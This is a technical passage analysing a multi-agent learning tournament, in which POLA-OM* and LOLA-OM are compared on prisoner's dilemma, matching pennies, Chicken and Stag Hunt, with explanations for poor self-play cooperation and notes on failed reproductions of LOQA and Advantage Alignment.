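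The rescaling is exact because multiplying all payoffs by c multiplies every gradient by c, and the smaller steps and larger penalty cancel that factor. POLA-OM* therefore behaves as it would with the original settings in a game with all payoffs divided by c. In Zhao and colleagues' game, the payoffs range from f/2 − 1 to f/2, so the highest and lowest differ by 1 for every f.

In the prisoner's dilemma, POLA-OM*'s inner step becomes 1, which matches LOLA-OM's look-ahead step and the naive learner's actual step size in the tournament. Given the same model of the opponent, POLA-OM* and LOLA-OM therefore predict the same response to any policy and differ only in how they update their own policies.

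### Scores in the prisoner's dilemma

In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Every pairing played 128 lifetimes for each combination of trained agents, and a method's score is its average reward per round against the other entrants.

POLA-OM* came fifth of nine with a score of 1.79. LOLA-OM came second with 1.96, behind DUOS with 2.18. The table shows what POLA-OM* and LOLA-OM earned against each opponent, and what the opponent earned.

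| Opponent | POLA-OM* | Its opponent | LOLA-OM | Its opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive learner | 3.75 | 1.26 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| Reciprocator | 2.28 | 1.24 | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| DUOS | 1.48 | 1.28 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| SHAPER | 1.59 | 1.61 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| M-FOS | 1.36 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| COALA-PG* | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.46 |
| The other of the two | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

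Reciprocator adds a reward for influencing the opponent's returns in response to the opponent's past behaviour. M-FOS-H is a version of M-FOS that takes as input the moves of the last match instead of the opponent's policy. COALA-PG* is a reconstruction of a method that learns from its own history of play.

POLA-OM* exploited the naive learner. It earned more than the 3 per round from mutual cooperation, while the naive learner earned little more than it would have from mutual defection. A TFT player cannot outscore its opponent, so POLA-OM* did not play TFT here. When LOLA-OM played the naive learner, each earned nearly 3.

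Against the other methods, POLA-OM* was hard to exploit but rarely cooperated. It never scored more than 0.07 per round below an opponent, but in most of these pairings both players scored between 1 and 1.6.

LOLA-OM's overall lead depends heavily on its pairings with DUOS, which mostly cooperated with LOLA-OM but not with POLA-OM*. Without those pairings, LOLA-OM averages 1.85 and POLA-OM* averages 1.83. The two methods still behaved very differently, though, and POLA-OM* made up most of what it lost against other opponents by scoring higher against the naive learner.

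The tournament score excludes games between copies of the same method. Lee and colleagues report scores for those games separately, on a scale where the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1. POLA-OM* scored 0.058, LOLA-OM 0.428, and naive learners 0.031.

The preprint does not report raw self-play rewards for POLA-OM*, but other numbers allow a rough estimate. DUOS scored 1 on this scale and earned 2.93 per round with copies of itself. A version of M-FOS trained for self-play scored 1.028 and earned 2.988. The worst entrant cannot have averaged less than 1, the reward for constant mutual defection. These figures put the bottom of the scale between 1 and about 1.1, so POLA-OM* earned about 1.1 to 1.2 in self-play, and LOLA-OM about 1.8 to 1.9. If all of POLA-OM*'s reward above 1 came from mutual cooperation, the two copies cooperated in fewer than one round in ten.

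LOLA-OM also did poorly compared with earlier experiments, in which LOLA agents with tabular policies and access to each other's parameters reliably learned TFT. The tournament conditions therefore seem to have hurt both methods, but POLA more than LOLA-OM.

### Matching pennies, Chicken and Stag Hunt

The other three games test POLA outside the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. Garcia Segura and colleagues also use them in their language model experiments, because each gives the players different incentives.

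- In matching pennies, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, so there is nothing to cooperate on.
- In Chicken, two players who swerve earn 3 each. A player who goes straight while the other swerves earns 4 and leaves the other with 1, but if both go straight, both earn 0.
- In Stag Hunt, two players who hunt stag earn 4 each. A player who hunts hare while the other hunts stag earns 3, and the stag hunter earns 0.

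| Game | POLA-OM* score | LOLA-OM score | POLA-OM* self-play | LOLA-OM self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.79 (5th of 9) | 1.96 (2nd) | 0.058 | 0.428 |
| Matching pennies | 0.03 (4th of 7) | −0.08 (6th) | none | none |
| Chicken | 1.34 (6th of 7) | 1.49 (4th) | 0.079 | 0.516 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.60 (2nd of 7) | 3.55 (4th) | 0.782 | 0.554 |

The scores are rewards per round, and the self-play columns use the 0-to-1 scale. Matching pennies has no self-play figure because the rewards of two copies always average 0.

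POLA-OM* did better than LOLA-OM in matching pennies and Stag Hunt, but worse in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In matching pennies, it won 0.12 per round from M-FOS and lost no more than 0.01 to any opponent, whereas LOLA-OM lost 0.16 to both M-FOS and DUOS. One plausible reason is that a proximal step is less prone to overshooting than a gradient step. However, the two methods also used different inner steps and discount factors in this game, so the difference may not come from their updates.

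Stag Hunt is easier for two selfish learners because neither gains by switching when both hunt stag, so they only have to coordinate on hunting stag. POLA-OM* earned at least 3.9 against both M-FOS and SHAPER, close to the maximum of 4. Its overall lead over LOLA-OM was only 0.05 per round, and Lee and colleagues give no error bars for individual pairings.

POLA-OM* shows a weakness more clearly in Chicken. It earned 3.87 against the naive learner, which nearly always swerved while POLA-OM* went straight. But it earned 0.09 against M-FOS and 0.03 against SHAPER, so these pairs crashed in almost every round. LOLA and ideal POLA have a similar fault in the tandem game, because both assume that the other player is a naive learner.

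The Chicken ranking depends strongly on which other rules take part. First and last place differ by only 0.22 per round. In a tournament without SHAPER, Lee and colleagues replaced a DUOS rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma with one trained on Chicken, which yields to opponents that go straight. POLA-OM*'s score rose from 1.60 to 2.20 with its own settings unchanged.

### Why copies of POLA-OM* rarely cooperated

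A lack of updates probably doesn't explain the low average, since Silent-Zebra's runs with plain tables needed only two and POLA-OM* can update after every match. Slow learning at the start would not lower the average this much either. If two copies had defected for ten matches and cooperated for the remaining 40, each would have averaged 2.6 per round.

Running too many updates is a more plausible problem. The longest published runs of outer POLA, which used pre-conditioned tables, stopped after ten updates. With a penalty weight of 0.1, each update can replace most of the agent's policy. Nobody has reported whether reciprocity between two such agents lasts for 50 updates.

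The payoffs and step sizes also differ from those in the published experiments, but not by much. Dividing the tournament's prisoner's dilemma payoffs by 5 gives a game in which defecting gains 0.4 against a cooperator and 0.2 against a defector. In Zhao and colleagues' game the gain is 1 − f/2 in both cases, so the tournament's average gain of 0.3 corresponds to f = 1.4. Silent-Zebra lowered the inner step size from 5 to 4 at that f, and Lee and colleagues used the equivalent of 5. Outer POLA reached reciprocity with both step sizes.

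The new payoffs do reduce how often a policy can forgive without making defection profitable. At γ = 0.96, it can forgive a single defection with a probability of at most 0.31, compared with 0.55 at f = 1.4. By this measure the tournament game is closer to f = 1.2, but outer POLA's tables forgave only 18% of the time at f = 1.25, so the payoffs alone probably do not explain the near-total defection.

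LOLA's first update offers another check. Suppose both players toss a coin in every state and the opponent model is perfect. With the tournament's settings, differentiating directly through the opponent's step raises LOLA-OM's logits in DC and CC by about 4 and lowers those in DD and CD by about 9. This is a large move towards reciprocity. The first pass of POLA-OM* points in the same direction because it simulates the same opponent. (This calculation is not in the preprint, and it covers only the start of training.)

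Errors in the opponent model could easily spoil that start. Zhao and colleagues' POLA-OM used 20 million observed moves before each update, while POLA-OM* uses 20. If both players cooperate with probability 0.5 in the first match, each state other than the start state occurs about five times, so even the observed frequency of cooperation in each of those states has a standard error of about 0.22.

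The model also adapts slowly. After the first match it takes one step of size 0.05 per match, so no logit can move by more than 1 each time, even if the fit sums the errors from all 20 rounds. A real opponent's logits can move several times as far in a single update, as the LOLA calculation shows. An agent may then optimise against a policy its opponent abandoned several matches ago. Once both players settle into defection, they also stop visiting the states that would show whether the other still reciprocates.

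This problem should also affect LOLA-OM, and its poor self-play score is consistent with that. It could be worse for POLA-OM*, because an agent can exploit the model's errors much more thoroughly in up to 5,000 passes than in a single gradient step. Zhao and colleagues did not test this combination. Their tabular agents had exact opponent models and took one outer step per update, and their recurrent agents had outer penalty weights of 100 or more.

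The rule itself may also encourage exploitation. POLA-OM* looks for the policy that does best after the opponent takes one naive step, which worked very well against a real naive learner. But two copies that each expect the other to give in can end up punishing each other. M-FOS and SHAPER trained only against naive learners, and in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken they also did very well against those learners and poorly against copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that this training taught them mainly to exploit.

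On this account, the published runs reached reciprocity either because they had exact parameters or because they stopped early. Giving POLA-OM* the opponent's true table, which the naive learner and M-FOS already receive, would help distinguish these explanations. If the copies then cooperated, the fitted model would be the main cause of their earlier failure to do so. If they cooperated for a few matches and then defected, the problem would be the repeated updates. The preprint does not include this test and reports POLA-OM*'s results only for whole lifetimes.

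### Plain tables are LOLA's best case

The tournament does not test the main claim for POLA, because both POLA-OM* and LOLA-OM used tables for their policies and opponent models. With tables, POLA has no distortion to remove, and Zhao and colleagues' tuned LOLA already learned tit-for-tat in every run.

A fair test of invariance would keep the tournament format and give both methods neural policies or pre-conditioned opponent models. LOLA-OM would probably lose much of its advantage, but the cause of POLA-OM*'s defection with plain tables would also have to be fixed.

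The result is evidence against a broader reading of the POLA paper, that POLA is the better choice whenever the goal is reciprocity. LOLA cooperated more than POLA with tabular policies, a rough opponent model and untuned settings. The comparison does not cover POLA-DiCE, because POLA-OM* relies on exact returns and was not entered in Lee and colleagues' Coin Game tournament.

### Reproduction failures and the authors' own entrant

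Lee and colleagues excluded LOQA, which had outperformed POLA in the Coin Game, and Advantage Alignment, which had matched LOQA there, because neither passed its reproduction check in the prisoner's dilemma. To pass, LOQA had to learn the published policy in at least two of three seeds. It did so in one seed with the settings from its paper and in none with those from its released code.

Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, three with LOLA's payoffs and three with every payoff raised by 1.5. The Advantage Alignment paper did not print the payoffs for this experiment, and the code had not been released, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it from LOQA's code. The failures may come from a missing detail. Six failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 39%, at the 95% confidence level.

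These checks show that the prisoner's dilemma results are hard to reproduce from the published information, though POLA's were easier because its code and exact commands are public. They do not overturn either method's Coin Game results, which used different networks and settings.

The format favoured DUOS in several ways. Lee and colleagues trained it on 20-round matches, with self-play making up 30% to 40% of the training mixture, and entered POLA-OM* with settings from a different experiment. They also chose the opponents, and that choice had a large effect on the rankings in Chicken. However, DUOS had less information than most of its rivals, and Lee and colleagues published unfavourable results, including its fifth place in Stag Hunt and its losses to six of eight opponents in the prisoner's dilemma.
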